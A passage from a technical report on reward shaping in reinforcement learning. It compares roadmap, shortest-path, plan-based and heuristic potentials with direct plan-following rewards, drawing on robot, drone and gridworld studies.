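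The designer first samples random positions and discards any that are inside obstacles. Suppose this leaves A at (3, 5), B at (3, 2) and C at (7, 2). The designer then joins nearby positions wherever the straight segment between them is free of obstacles. This gives three edges: G–A (5 m), A–B (3 m) and B–C (4 m). C is directly south of the goal, but the wall blocks the segment between them. Searching back from G gives path lengths to G of 5 m from A, 8 m from B and 12 m from C.

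The robot will rarely be exactly at one of these points. To find the distance from any other position, the designer can take each point the robot could reach in a straight line, add the length of that line to the point's own distance to the goal, and keep the smallest total. For a robot at (6, 2), C is one metre away but gives a total of 13. B is three metres away and gives 11, so the robot's distance is 11.

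| Position | Straight-line distance | Roadmap distance | True shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B (3, 2) | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| C (7, 2) | 6.0 | 12.0 | 9.3 |
| Robot (6, 2) | 6.1 | 11.0 | 8.5 |

Let the potential be minus the distance, with γ = 0.99. If the robot moves half a metre west, towards the opening, the roadmap potential gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10.5) + 11, or about 0.61. Moving half a metre east gives −0.39. With the straight-line potential, moving east gives the higher reward, 0.12 compared with −0.04 for moving west.

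The roadmap distances are too long because the route has to pass through the sampled points. A robot small enough to cut the corner at the end of the wall could get from C to the goal in 9.3 metres. Adding samples near the opening would reduce this error. The estimate can also jump. As the robot drives west from (6, 2), its roadmap distance drops from 9.5 to about 8.4 metres when it passes x = 4.5, because it can then reach A in a straight line. With the potential-based formula, the robot can't build up reward by driving back and forth across this point, because it loses the gain each time it goes back.

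### What a straight edge leaves out

More samples can't correct errors that come from ignoring how the robot moves. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) models a car whose heading changes at a rate of (v/L) tan φ, where v is its speed, L the distance between its axles and φ the steering angle. The car's turning radius is therefore L/tan φ. With 2.5 metres between the axles and a maximum steering angle of 30 degrees, its tightest turn has a radius of about 4.3 metres, so it could not make the right-angled turn at B. The roadmap also gives a car at a given position the same potential whether it faces the goal or faces away from it.

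To measure how much such errors matter, Faust and colleagues built roadmaps of office buildings in two ways in *PRM-RL*. The usual way joined positions by collision-free straight lines. The other joined two positions only if a trained reinforcement learning agent could drive between them in at least 17 of 20 simulated trials.

In the three test buildings, the straight-line roadmaps predicted that every planned route would succeed, but the simulated robot completed only 8% to 18% of its journeys. With the tested edges, the predicted success rates were 91% to 95%, and the robot completed 38% to 56% of its journeys. In one building, the average planned route on the straight-line roadmap was about 59 metres long, with an expected travel time of 54 seconds. On the tested roadmap, it was about 65 metres long, with an expected travel time of 122 seconds. A potential based on straight-line travel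 times could therefore be wrong by a factor of about two.

*PRM-RL* uses the roadmap only to supply waypoints for the short-range controller and doesn't turn these costs into rewards. Faust and colleagues train the controller on one small map, with rewards for reaching a nearby target and staying away from obstacles. Moving the robot to a new building is easy because only the roadmap has to change, but the robot always needs a roadmap.

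### Bonuses for progress along a plan

Several robotics researchers have turned planned routes into rewards without using the potential-based formula. *Overcoming Exploration* (Cai, Aasi and colleagues, 2022) uses RRT*, a planner that grows a tree of collision-free positions from the start and keeps looking for shorter branches. The method places a small ball around each point on the best path in the tree. The robot receives a fixed bonus when it enters a ball closer to the goal along the path than any it has already entered in that episode. Reaching the goal gives a much larger reward, and hitting an obstacle gives a penalty.

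The robot can collect each bonus only once per episode, so it can't loop back for the same one. But this means the same position doesn't always give a bonus. To make the rewards predictable, Cai and colleagues add the robot's progress along the path to its state. Their planner ignores the robot's dynamics, so the path may be impossible to follow exactly, but the robot can miss some balls and still collect bonuses at later ones.

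They tested this on a simulated car and a simulated quadrotor, which had to visit several regions in order. Over 200 trials per sub-task, their robots succeeded nearly every time, while the alternatives never did. One alternative used the same kind of path bonus but trained a single policy for the whole journey instead of one for each leg. The robots therefore needed the task split into shorter pieces as well as the path bonus.

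Cai and colleagues prove that if the goal reward is sufficiently larger than the bonus, the best policy has some chance of completing the task. This guarantee is much weaker than policy invariance. Suppose the planned path takes 14 moves and passes through nine balls, while a shortcut takes ten moves and passes through three. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 and a goal reward of 10, following the plan is worth about 17 and taking the shortcut about 12. The best policy therefore follows the plan, although the shortcut is better for the task. With a goal reward of 1,000, the totals are about 886 and 916, so the best policy takes the shortcut.

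Luo and Cai replace the single path with a roadmap. They run Dijkstra's algorithm backward from the goal to find the cost of reaching it from each roadmap point, and give the robot a bonus whenever it reaches a new lowest cost. A position within a fixed radius of a point counts as being at that point, and a position that isn't within that radius of any point has infinite cost.

Luo and Cai compared the two kinds of plan in a three-dimensional maze of 4×4×4 rooms. When every planned path was feasible, both bonuses led to success. When three doors on one floor were blocked, the single-path bonus failed completely because the robot could no longer reach the remaining balls, leaving only the sparse reward. With the roadmap, success stayed near 100% because the bonus also covered rooms on other routes. However, the roadmap requires a new search for each new goal.

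A designer can also give a single reward at the end of an attempt, based on the remaining distance. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for mazes. Half of the reward is for progress and half is for reaching the goal by a short route, so only a shortest route gets the full reward of 1. In the twelve-move maze, an agent that stops in the gap has covered half the distance and gets 0.25. An agent that reaches the goal in 16 moves gets 0.5 for progress and 0.5 × 12/16 for its route, or 0.875 in total.

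### Do shortest-path distances work better?

Straight-line distances remain popular because they don't require a map of the obstacles. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) used the potential-based formula without discounting, and one of their potentials counted the moves to the goal as if there were no obstacles. Most of the evidence for shortest-path distances comes from studies that used other reward formulas.

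In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) trained agents to push a simulated ball through a maze. They used PPO and TD3 to compare a sparse reward with rewards based on straight-line distance and shortest-path distance. The agent received the distance reward for being in a cell, whether or not it had made progress. The shortest-path reward worked best overall, while the straight-line reward had misleading peaks and depended heavily on the shape of the maze.

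They also tested giving the shortest-path reward in only some cells. The reward is βᵈ⁺¹ in cells whose distance d from the goal is a multiple of k, 0 in other cells and 1 at the goal. For standard PPO and TD3, they subtracted 1 from every reward. With β = 0.9 and k = 4, a ball resting four cells from the goal then gets −0.41 per time step. To reach the goal, where the reward is 0, it has to cross three cells that give −1 per time step. Going on to the goal is still the best policy, but when k was large, the standard algorithms tended not to learn it and settled in the intermediate cells that carry the shortest-path reward.

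Veviurko and colleagues avoided this problem by training the agent to maximise the largest single reward in an episode, discounted for time, instead of the sum of rewards. An agent trained this way gains nothing by staying in an intermediate cell, and it learned for every k they tried. The shortfall therefore came from how the agent was rewarded, since the distances were correct.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, used Dijkstra distances to train drones. Before training, they computed the distance to the goal throughout a three-dimensional grid of each scene. The drone's reward at each time step included the reduction in this distance. The drone received only a depth image, its own motion and the direction of the goal.

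They then tested the drones in eight new scenes, with 50 flights per scene, and compared them with drones trained on straight-line distance. None of these drones had the map during the tests.

| Target speed | Success with straight-line reward | Success with shortest-path reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% |
| 5 m/s | 35.00% | 67.75% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% |

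The drones differed only in the distance used for their navigation reward, so this is good evidence that the distance measure matters. It also shows the limits of a distance that ignores speed, since more than half of the flights at 9 m/s still failed. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for approaching obstacles too fast, success rose to 94% at 5 m/s but fell slightly at 7 and 9 m/s.

Zhang and colleagues' reward isn't exactly potential-based, because it omits γ and caps how much the drone can gain or lose in one time step. With a cap of 5 centimetres, for example, a drone could retreat 8 centimetres in one step and lose only 5, then return in two steps of 4 and gain 8. They don't report any drones doing this, but the invariance theorem no longer rules it out.

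All of these methods need a map during training, which a designer has in simulation but a robot learning in an unfamiliar building does not. *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation* (2022) calls exact knowledge of the distance to the goal a strong assumption outside certain simulators.

### A controlled comparison

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the two distances with the exact potential-based formula. They did 160 PPO training runs, ten for each combination of reward, task and field of view. Within each task and field of view, only the reward varied. They chose most of the comparisons and statistical tests before running the experiments.

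Both tasks take place on a 9×9 grid with a new map in every episode. LavaCrossing has a strip of lava with one opening, and SimpleCrossing replaces the lava with an ordinary wall. The agent sees either a 7×7 or a 5×5 window and has no memory. Each run lasts three million steps.

The main measure is the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training. An agent that solved every test map from the beginning would score 1. The numbers in brackets show how many of the ten runs never learned the task.

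| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both view sizes. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit.

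The difference came from how often agents found the opening in the lava. With the 7×7 view, 23% of the final episodes under the straight-line potential ran out of time before the agent crossed the lava, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential. On SimpleCrossing with the same view, agents already did so well without shaping that a better potential could improve results only a little.

The form of the reward mattered even more than the choice of distance. No agent learned either task in the 20 runs with a one-sided bonus, although these runs used the same straight-line distance as the potential-based runs. In episodes that ran out of time, agents with the one-sided bonus collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for agents with the potential-based formula.

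Even with the exact formula, shaping led to more deaths early in training. With the 7×7 view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. As with the pit in the corridor, the cause is that end states have zero potential. Stepping into lava raises the agent's potential from negative to zero at once, which gives a larger shaping reward than a step towards the goal. The straight-line potential also draws the agent towards the lava strip rather than towards its opening, which probably explains why it caused more deaths than the shortest-path potential.

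The results on SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view are harder to explain. The straight-line potential slowed learning there (p = 0.002). The three failures with the shortest-path potential lowered its average, but the runs varied too much to show a clear difference from no shaping (p = 0.22).

Reversing the sign of the small bonus that the negative potentials add on every step did not remove the failures. The bonus had seemed a likely cause because, in the three failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while one that reached the goal collected only 2.11 to 2.14.

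Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes, but tested neither. One is that their software rescales rewards during training, which changes the size of the shaping rewards. The other is that the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict future reward, may be unable to learn the shaped values from such a small view. Two places can look identical through a 5×5 window and still be at different distances from the goal, so the critic can't predict both correctly.

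## How do symbolic plans and abstract models become rewards?

Distance to the goal is a good guide when the agent only has to reach a location. Many tasks also depend on what the agent has already done, such as which keys it has picked up. Planners can handle these tasks if the designer describes them with facts and actions instead of positions.

### Describing a task with facts and actions

The classic notation for this is STRIPS. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Gehring, Asai and colleagues, 2021) defines a STRIPS state as the set of facts that are currently true. An action's preconditions are facts that the state must contain, and its effects are a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add.

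Grześ and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, needed only two kinds of action for a maze with five rooms and two halls. The agent has to collect six flags, A to F, and take them to an exit in room D. Here is one example of each kind:

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVE(room C, room E) | Agent in room C; room C next to room E | Agent in room C | Agent in room E |
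| TAKE(flag E, room E) | Agent in room E; flag E in room E | Flag E in room E | Flag E taken |

The planner used the list of doors and flag locations to find a 16-action plan. The plan starts with moving from hall A through hall B to room C and taking flag C, and it ends with taking flag D in room D.

### A potential that counts plan steps

The learning agent moves one cell at a time on a 13×18 grid, so the designer needs a rule that connects cells to the plan. Grześ and Kudenko's rule maps each combination of cell and flags taken to an *abstract state*, which records only the area the agent is in and the flags it has taken. This reduces about 15,000 combinations to 448 abstract states.

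The potential of a detailed state is the step number of its abstract state in the plan. It is 0 in hall A at the start, 2 when the agent enters room C and 3 when it has taken flag C. With γ = 0.99, taking flag C gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. Each move within room C afterwards gives −0.03, whatever its direction.

The agent therefore still has to work out how to complete each step by trial and error. In the twelve-move maze from the start of this report, a plan with the step "pass the western gap" would reward the agent for entering the gap, which is six moves from S. An agent moving at random reaches the gap in six moves about once in 800 attempts, compared with about once in 670,000 for reaching the exit in twelve.

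A designer could skip the planner and use the number of flags collected as the potential. Grześ and Kudenko point out that this draws the agent to the nearest flag, which can be a poor choice. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, always visiting the nearest unvisited town can produce a long tour.

### When the agent leaves the plan

Only 17 of the 448 abstract states are in the plan, and the designer has to choose potentials for the rest. The simplest choice is zero, but this can trap the agent if the plan contains an error.

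Suppose the planner wrongly assumes a door between rooms E and B. Its plan has the agent in room E with three flags at step 6 and in room B at step 7. The real agent has to go back through room C and hall B, and the plan includes neither place with those three flags. If states off the plan have zero potential, the agent loses 6 as soon as it leaves room E. It gets this back when it enters room B, but a learner that has not yet found that route has experienced only the loss and may stay where it is.

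Grześ and Kudenko instead give a state off the plan the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. Room C and hall B then both keep a potential of 6. The shaping rewards for the three moves between areas are:

| Move | Zero off the plan | Last plan step |
|---|---|---|
| Room E to room C | −6.00 | −0.06 |
| Room C to hall B | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Hall B to room B | 6.93 | 0.93 |

The last-step rule removes the large penalty, although some learners in their experiments still failed to recover from this kind of error.

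The rule also requires memory of how the agent reached a state. Room A with no flags is off the plan, and the agent can enter it from hall A (step 0) or hall B (step 1). The same state then has a potential of 0 or 1 depending on the route, whereas the original invariance theorem requires the potential to be a function of the state.

To limit these changes, Grześ and Kudenko store the highest potential that each off-plan state has received and use it on later visits. The stored potentials can only rise, and never above 16, so they eventually settle. As a side effect, the agent can gain by leaving the plan. Once room A has a stored potential of 1, entering it from hall A gives a shaping reward of 0.99. The agent loses this reward if it goes back.

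Another solution is to include the last plan step in the agent's state, as Cai and colleagues did with progress along a path. The potential is then an ordinary function of the larger state, so the theorem applies. However, a learner that uses a table may need up to 17 times as many entries.

### One plan or a value for every abstract state

A single plan is also a poor guide for an agent that starts with a different but reasonable step. For example, if the agent takes flag D first, it can't put the flag back, so its state won't match the plan again until it is in room D with all six flags.

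The alternative is to solve the whole abstract model. Marthi (2007), in *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, proposed learning a shaped reward from groups of states and multi-step actions that the designer supplies, and reported significantly faster learning. Grześ and Kudenko adapted this idea to their maze. Because they already knew which abstract states were connected, they could compute the values directly by repeating the update

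V(z) ← max [R(z, z') + γV(z')],

where z is an abstract state, the maximum is over the abstract states z' that the agent can reach next, and R(z, z') is the reward for the move. The potential of a detailed state is the value of its abstract state. Wherever the agent is, the potential now rises along the best remaining route.

In Grześ and Kudenko's maze, SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, performed worse with the full set of abstract-state values than with a single plan. In the first 50 episodes of one run with each potential, the agent visited 202 abstract states with the full set and 106 with the single plan. They argue that the agent tried so many promising routes that it learned none of the long ones well and settled mostly on short routes with few flags. One run with each potential is weak evidence for this explanation. If the explanation is right, a designer could solve the full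 model, extract its best route and reward only progress along that route.

Computing a value for every abstract state soon takes a lot of computation, because each additional flag doubles the number of states, while a symbolic planner doesn't have to list them all. But most STRIPS planners ignore how long each action takes, so they may choose a plan with few steps and a lot of walking. The value update can take this into account.

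### Learning the abstract model

When nobody can write down the abstract model, the agent can learn one. In the method of Lo, Roice and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, the designer supplies a set of subgoals, and the agent learns a policy for reaching each one from nearby states. It also learns two numbers for each nearby state s and subgoal g. One is r(s, g), the discounted reward it can expect on the way. The other is Γ(s, g), the probability of arriving, discounted for the time it takes. The agent uses these to compute the value of each subgoal, and then estimates the value of any other state as

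v(s) = max [r(s, g) + Γ(s, g)v(g)],

where the maximum is over the nearby subgoals.

In the twelve-move maze, the subgoals could be the gap and the exit. The gap is six moves from the exit, so with γ = 0.95 its value is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. S is also six moves from the gap, so Γ is 0.95⁶, or 0.74. The estimate for S is 0.74 × 0.77, or 0.57, which is its true value under the best policy. The agent can compute this estimate without predicting the cells in between.

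An earlier version of the method mixed these estimates into the values the agent was learning to predict. *Goal Space Planning with Reward Shaping* (Roice, 2024) explains that this can restrict the agent to routes through the subgoals and pass on errors in the learned models. Roice found that the estimates worked better as potentials, which don't limit the final policy in this way.

Lo and colleagues tested the potentials in a four-room grid and in two tasks where a ball has to get around obstacles. Learners with shaping came close to their best performance within 75 episodes in the simpler ball task and 100 in the harder one. Learners without shaping took longer but eventually found routes of about the same length. The researchers trained the subgoal models for the four-room grid beforehand, so that comparison leaves out the experience needed to learn them.

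Some states in the ball tasks had no subgoal nearby and therefore no estimate. The method gives no shaping reward for moves into or out of these states, so the terms of the potential-based formula no longer all cancel. An agent could in principle move to a high potential, leave through an area without estimates, return at a low potential and repeat the loop, collecting shaping reward on each climb. Lo and colleagues don't report this behaviour.

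When Lo and colleagues replaced the simpler learner with a neural network but kept the same potential, the network learned a worse policy. The shaping rewards were occasionally ten times as large as the task reward, so the researchers tried scaling these rewards down or capping them. Scaling every shaping reward by the same factor is safe in theory because it is equivalent to scaling the potential, but capping can stop the shaping rewards from cancelling out.

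In *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*, Burden and Kudenko (2020) report a similar difficulty with an older method that learns its potential almost entirely from the agent's own experience. The method did not extend well to deep learning, and they had to modify it to work with DQN.

### Planning heuristics as potentials

Symbolic planners can supply potentials. Many of them, like A*, choose which states to explore using a *heuristic* h that estimates the number of actions left. A common way to compute h is to assume that actions never delete facts. In the flag maze, the agent would then still count as being in every room it had visited, so it would never have to walk back. The shortest plan has 12 actions in this simplified problem and 16 in the real one.

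Gehring and colleagues turned such heuristics into potentials. The obvious formula is Φ = −h, but they noted two problems with it. Some heuristics return infinity when the goal is out of reach. And when the agent discounts future rewards, −h is not the true value of a state even if h is exactly right. In a task with a reward of −1 per action, they therefore used

Φ(s) = −(1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a state 100 actions from the goal has a potential of about −63, and a state with no route to the goal has a potential of −100.

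They trained agents on small problems in eight standard planning domains. They then used the learned values to guide a search through larger problems, with a limit of 100,000 evaluated states. The table shows how many of 250 test problems the search solved in three of the domains with one of their heuristics. The results for trained agents are averages over 20 runs.

| Domain | Heuristic alone | Trained without shaping | Trained with shaping |
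|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 126 | 73 | 187 |
| Ferry transport | 138 | 40 | 234 |
| Logistics | 106 | 0 | 54 |

Shaping helped in all three domains, and agents with shaping also reached the goal more often during training. In logistics, however, the search solved more problems with the original heuristic than with what the agents had learned from it. A designer who has a good heuristic should therefore check that training improves on it.

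### Nine training signals for the same learner

Gehring and colleagues' agents learned values. Lo and colleagues expect potentials to help algorithms such as PPO much less, because these algorithms update the policy using a long sum of rewards in which the potentials cancel.

How much cancels depends on a setting of PPO called λ. Suppose the critic starts by predicting zero everywhere. The shaping rewards then contribute

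−Φ(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …]

to PPO's estimate of how good an action in state s₀ was. If λ is 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every action. With the common setting λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, actions still get credit for leading to higher potentials over roughly the next 17 moves. PPO can therefore learn something from a potential, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar's PPO agents did benefit from one on LavaCrossing.

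*Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari et al., 2026) tested PPO on nine domains from a 2023 planning competition. It compared nine training signals, keeping the network and learning settings fixed. Most of the signals use the number of goal conditions that a state satisfies, such as how many packages are in the right place. On each problem, the agent acted until it reached the goal, had no usable action left or reached the 30-second time limit. PPO then updated the policy before the agent started the next problem, and training went through the whole set ten times.

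| Training signal | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reward at the end, plus a heuristic potential | 41.6% |
| Reward at the end for the goal conditions satisfied | 40.4% |
| Reward for each change in the number of satisfied conditions | 39.5% |
| Reward at the end, minus a fixed cost per step | 39.1% |
| Reward for each change, minus a cost that shrinks over time | 38.9% |
| Reward for each change, minus a fixed cost per step | 38.6% |
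| Reward only for beating the episode's best state so far | 32.6% |
| Reward for each change relative to the current number | 28.1% |
| Comparisons between pairs of trajectories, with no reward | 23.5% |

The heuristic potential ranked first, but beat the final reward by only 1.2 percentage points. It did better in five domains and worse in four. About two thirds of the gap comes from the blocks domain, where the solve rate was 70.2% with the potential and 62.9% with the final reward. There were only three runs, and results in this domain varied a lot between them, with a standard deviation of more than 5 points for both signals. In Sokoban and two other hard domains, the solve rate was no more than 8% with either signal, so the potential didn't make these problems solvable, which is mainly what designers hope shaping will do.

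The agents trained with the potential also often produced much longer solutions, although the potential didn't make long solutions more rewarding than short ones. Shuhailo and colleagues trained agents both with γ = 1 and with γ = 0.99. Without discounting (γ = 1), short and long solutions earn the same final reward and the same total shaping reward, so the agent has no incentive to be quick. With γ = 0.99, the short solution has the higher return with or without shaping, so an agent that produces a longer one has not fully learned to maximize its return.

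These results don't show that heuristics are useless as potentials. The final reward already gave partial credit for satisfying some of the goal conditions, so it was more informative than a reward given only for complete success. Shuhailo and colleagues also tested the agents on the same problems they had trained on, so the results don't show whether potentials help with new ones. Shaping helped much more in Gehring and colleagues' study, but that study used a different learner, network and test, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. The percentages also don't show how quickly the agents learned.

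### Planning again from wherever the agent is

So far, the plan has affected the agent only through its rewards. Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, also tell the agent what the next step is. At each moment, their method does the following:

1. It maps the agent's exact position and surroundings to an abstract state.
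2. It looks up the best next abstract state, planning again if the agent has strayed from the previous plan.
3. It gives that next state to the policy as an extra input, and the policy chooses an action.
4. It adds a potential-based shaping reward, where the potential is minus the cost of the remaining abstract plan.

The agent therefore gains by reaching the suggested state or any other state with a lower-cost plan. Because the method can plan from any abstract state, it needs no special rule for agents that leave the plan.

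Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that giving the policy the suggestion as an extra input doesn't rule out the best policy. The suggestion depends only on the current state and the task, so a policy that receives it can still do anything it could have done otherwise. If the learner eventually finds the best policy, it does so even with a very inaccurate abstract model. The proof doesn't cover how long this takes.

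They tested the method on simulated tasks with continuous movement, a reward only for success and hundreds of steps per episode. The agent had to get around walls or lava, fetch a key to open a door, or drag a particular object to a target. They tried two abstract models: a *grid model* that divided the floor into cells, and a *room model* that recorded only which room the agent was in and which objects it was near.

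They compared their agent with four alternatives:

- an agent with the same shaping rewards but no suggested next state
- LTL2Action, which received suggestions from the same planner but not the plan-based rewards
- AAVI, which learns a separate policy for each high-level action
- HIGL, which builds its own graph of landmarks as it explores

Over five training runs per task, the new method with the grid model had the highest success rate and needed the least experience. The agent without suggestions did as well in a U-shaped maze and almost as well in the key and door task, but it struggled when the layout varied more between episodes. In the lava task, it had the same shaping rewards as the full method but could not adapt to new arrangements of lava, so the suggestions must have made the difference there. LTL2Action, which had suggestions but no shaping rewards, eventually learned the key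 task but failed with even one strip of lava, so suggestions alone were not enough.

The room model worked well for the key task. But in the U-shaped maze and the lava task, the whole floor is a single room, so the potential hardly changed on the way to the goal and the agent learned little.

A finer model can also mislead the agent. If one grid cell contains a locked door and the floor on both sides of it, the agent's cell doesn't show which side it is on, so the plan may include an impossible step. Jewett and Saisubramanian avoided this by assigning the floor on each side to the neighbouring cell. Other mismatches remained, such as the agent slipping through a partly open door before it was classed as open in the model.

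They also tested the agents on new tasks without further training. After training on mazes with at most one wall, the agent with the grid model succeeded more than 90% of the time in mazes with two or three. After learning to deliver red and blue objects, it succeeded about 60% of the time with green and yellow ones. The planner still received a correct description of each new task and supplied the agent's next destination. The results therefore show that the agent can follow good directions in an unfamiliar maze, but not that it could find the goal without them.

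## What is gained and lost by rewarding the plan directly?

Under potential-based shaping, an agent gains reward by advancing along a plan and later loses it, all at once if it retreats or gradually if it stands still. Schubert and colleagues removed this loss. Their method, *final-volume-preserving shaping*, rewards the agent at every time step for being near the plan and far along it. This can change the best policy, so they guarantee only that the agent still ends up where the best policy for the task would have taken it. With this method, simulated robots learned tasks that they almost never learned with potential-based shaping.

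### A guarantee about the destination

Suppose the episode continues after the agent reaches the exit of the twelve-move maze, and the agent receives 1 for every time step it spends at the exit. The best policy walks to the exit and stays. The exit is the task's *optimal final volume*, written G, which is the smallest set of states that is certain to contain an optimal agent from some finite time onward. A shaped reward preserves the final volume if its best policy also eventually stays inside G. The agent may take a different route, and the designer may change the discount factor.

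The guarantee applies to tasks with a reward of 1 for every move into a goal region B, which contains G, and 0 for every other move. The designer keeps the reward of 1 inside B and can choose any rewards elsewhere, up to a cap Δ below 1. According to the theorem, some discount factor γ below 1 then preserves the final volume.

The proof compares two agents. One never enters B, so it gets at most Δ per step, or Δ/(1 − γ) in total. The other follows the best policy for the original task, enters G on move n and stays there. Even if it gets nothing on the way, its total is γⁿ⁻¹/(1 − γ). Going to the goal is therefore better whenever

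γⁿ⁻¹ > Δ.

As γ approaches 1, so does the left side, which means that a large enough γ always satisfies the condition.

A second theorem applies this to a plan, given as a list of L states of which the last lies in B. In the experiments, the reward outside B was

½ × (k/L) × exp(−d²/2σ²),

where k is the position in the list of the plan state nearest to the agent, d is the agent's distance from that state, and σ controls how quickly the reward falls with distance. Schubert and colleagues used σ = 0.2 on a table 3 units wide. Halfway along the plan, the reward is 0.25 exactly on the plan, 0.15 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.03 at a distance of 0.4. *Learning to Execute* (2021) later reused this kind of reward for policies that receive the plan as an input.

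Noise complicates the definition. If random disturbances can occasionally push even an optimal agent anywhere, the smallest set certain to contain it is the whole state space. G then no longer lies within B, and the theorem doesn't apply. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge this and treat very unlikely departures as impossible.

### How potential-based rewards can cancel out

Schubert and colleagues explain the advantage of direct rewards with a toy example. An agent on a line of cells has to move right to a flag and then grab it. The discount factor γ is 0.7. The agent has experienced two episodes. In one it always moved left, and in the other it always moved right and reached the flag but didn't grab it.

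Suppose the potential is 0.5 in the flag's cell and 0 elsewhere. Arriving gives a shaping reward of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Leaving gives −0.5, which is −0.35 when discounted to the time of arrival. The two cancel, so these episodes give the agent no evidence that moving right is better than moving left.

The direct reward is 1 for grabbing the flag and 0.5 for being in its cell without grabbing it. Leaving the cell has no penalty to cancel the 0.5. If the flag is two moves from the start, the 0.5 reward adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the estimated value of moving right at the start. This gives the agent a reason to go back to the flag, where it may try grabbing it.

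The same thing happens on longer routes, because the shaping total depends only on where an episode starts and where and when it ends. If two agents fail the task but stop in the same place at the same time, they get the same return, even if one followed the plan and the other wandered. The direct reward gives more to the agent that followed the plan.

The cancellation in the toy example also depends on the learning algorithm. Schubert and colleagues assume an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the value of the actor's current policy. That policy always moves right, so the critic's estimate includes the penalty for leaving the flag, which cancels the 0.35 for arriving. Q-learning instead bases its estimate for the flag's cell on the best-rated action there. Grabbing the flag is untried and still has its starting value of 0, which is better than the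 penalty for leaving. The 0.35 is therefore not cancelled, and a designer using Q-learning might gain less from switching to direct rewards.

### The robot experiments

The main test was the box-pushing task with the noisy tool and the hand-made plan. The robot has to push a box 0.4 units wide to within 0.1 units of a target position, in any orientation. Its tool moves at most 0.1 units per time step.

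Schubert and colleagues trained 40 agents with each type of reward, using DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous movements that learns from stored experience. Every training episode began from the same position and lasted a random number of steps, up to 300. To test an agent, they ran it 30 times and averaged the box's final distance from the target. They counted an agent as consistently successful if this average was below 0.1, so it had to succeed in nearly every run.

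With the direct reward, some agents met this standard after about 300 training episodes, or 45,000 time steps. No agent trained with potential-based shaping or without shaping met it within 1,500 episodes.

The other tests gave similar results. In two more pushing tasks, most agents with the direct reward succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes. With potential-based shaping, one agent in 40 succeeded at the easier task within 1,000 episodes, and none succeeded at the harder one. Schubert and colleagues also tried two pick-and-place tasks, in which the tool must grasp a disk by touching it in the right area, then carry it to a target. In these tasks, the state and plan also record whether the tool is holding the disk. Some agents with the direct reward succeeded after about 300 episodes, and none without it did.

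To check that the result didn't depend on DDPG, Schubert and colleagues repeated two pushing tasks with PPO. The direct reward was only slightly better on the easier task but much better on the harder one, where the tool has to go around the box before pushing it. PPO typically needed far more experience than DDPG with either type of shaping.

### Was the comparison fair?

For potential-based shaping, Schubert and colleagues used the same plan formula for the potential, but multiplied it by 50 for pushing and 30 for pick-and-place so that the two types of reward had a similar scale. They compared several values of σ and a simpler formula based only on the box's distance from the target. The simpler formula worked best on an easy task but failed as a potential on a harder one, because it contains no information about the route around the box. They chose the plan formula with σ = 0.2 because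 it worked reliably for both methods. They don't report results for other multipliers, so it isn't clear how much the choice of 50 mattered.

A different potential might also have done better. With γ = 0.9, a move earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than a ninth. Advancing from state 20 to state 21 of the plan raises it by only a twentieth, so the shaping reward is negative, whatever the multiplier. Standing still earns an even lower reward, so the potential still ranks the two actions correctly. Müller and Kudenko's exponential potentials would reduce this problem.

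The multiplier also makes resting at the goal less rewarding in the short term than resting halfway along the plan. An agent resting at the goal, where the potential is 25, gets the task reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −2.5, a total of −1.5 per step. Halfway along the plan, it gets −1.25. Going to the goal is still the best policy because of the potential the agent gains on the way, but the critic has to learn how these large amounts offset each other. In the experiments, direct rewards beat this particular potential by a wide margin, but a better-designed one might narrow the gap.

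### When waiting beats finishing

The drawback of the direct reward is that the agent can earn it by waiting. In the experiments, the cap was 0.5 and γ was 0.9. An agent that waits forever at a reward of 0.5 per step gets 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent already in the goal region gets 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 by staying there, but an agent that still has to travel gets less because of discounting.

The table compares these totals for an agent that gets no reward on the way to the goal. It also covers the case where the episode ends at the goal with a single reward of 1.

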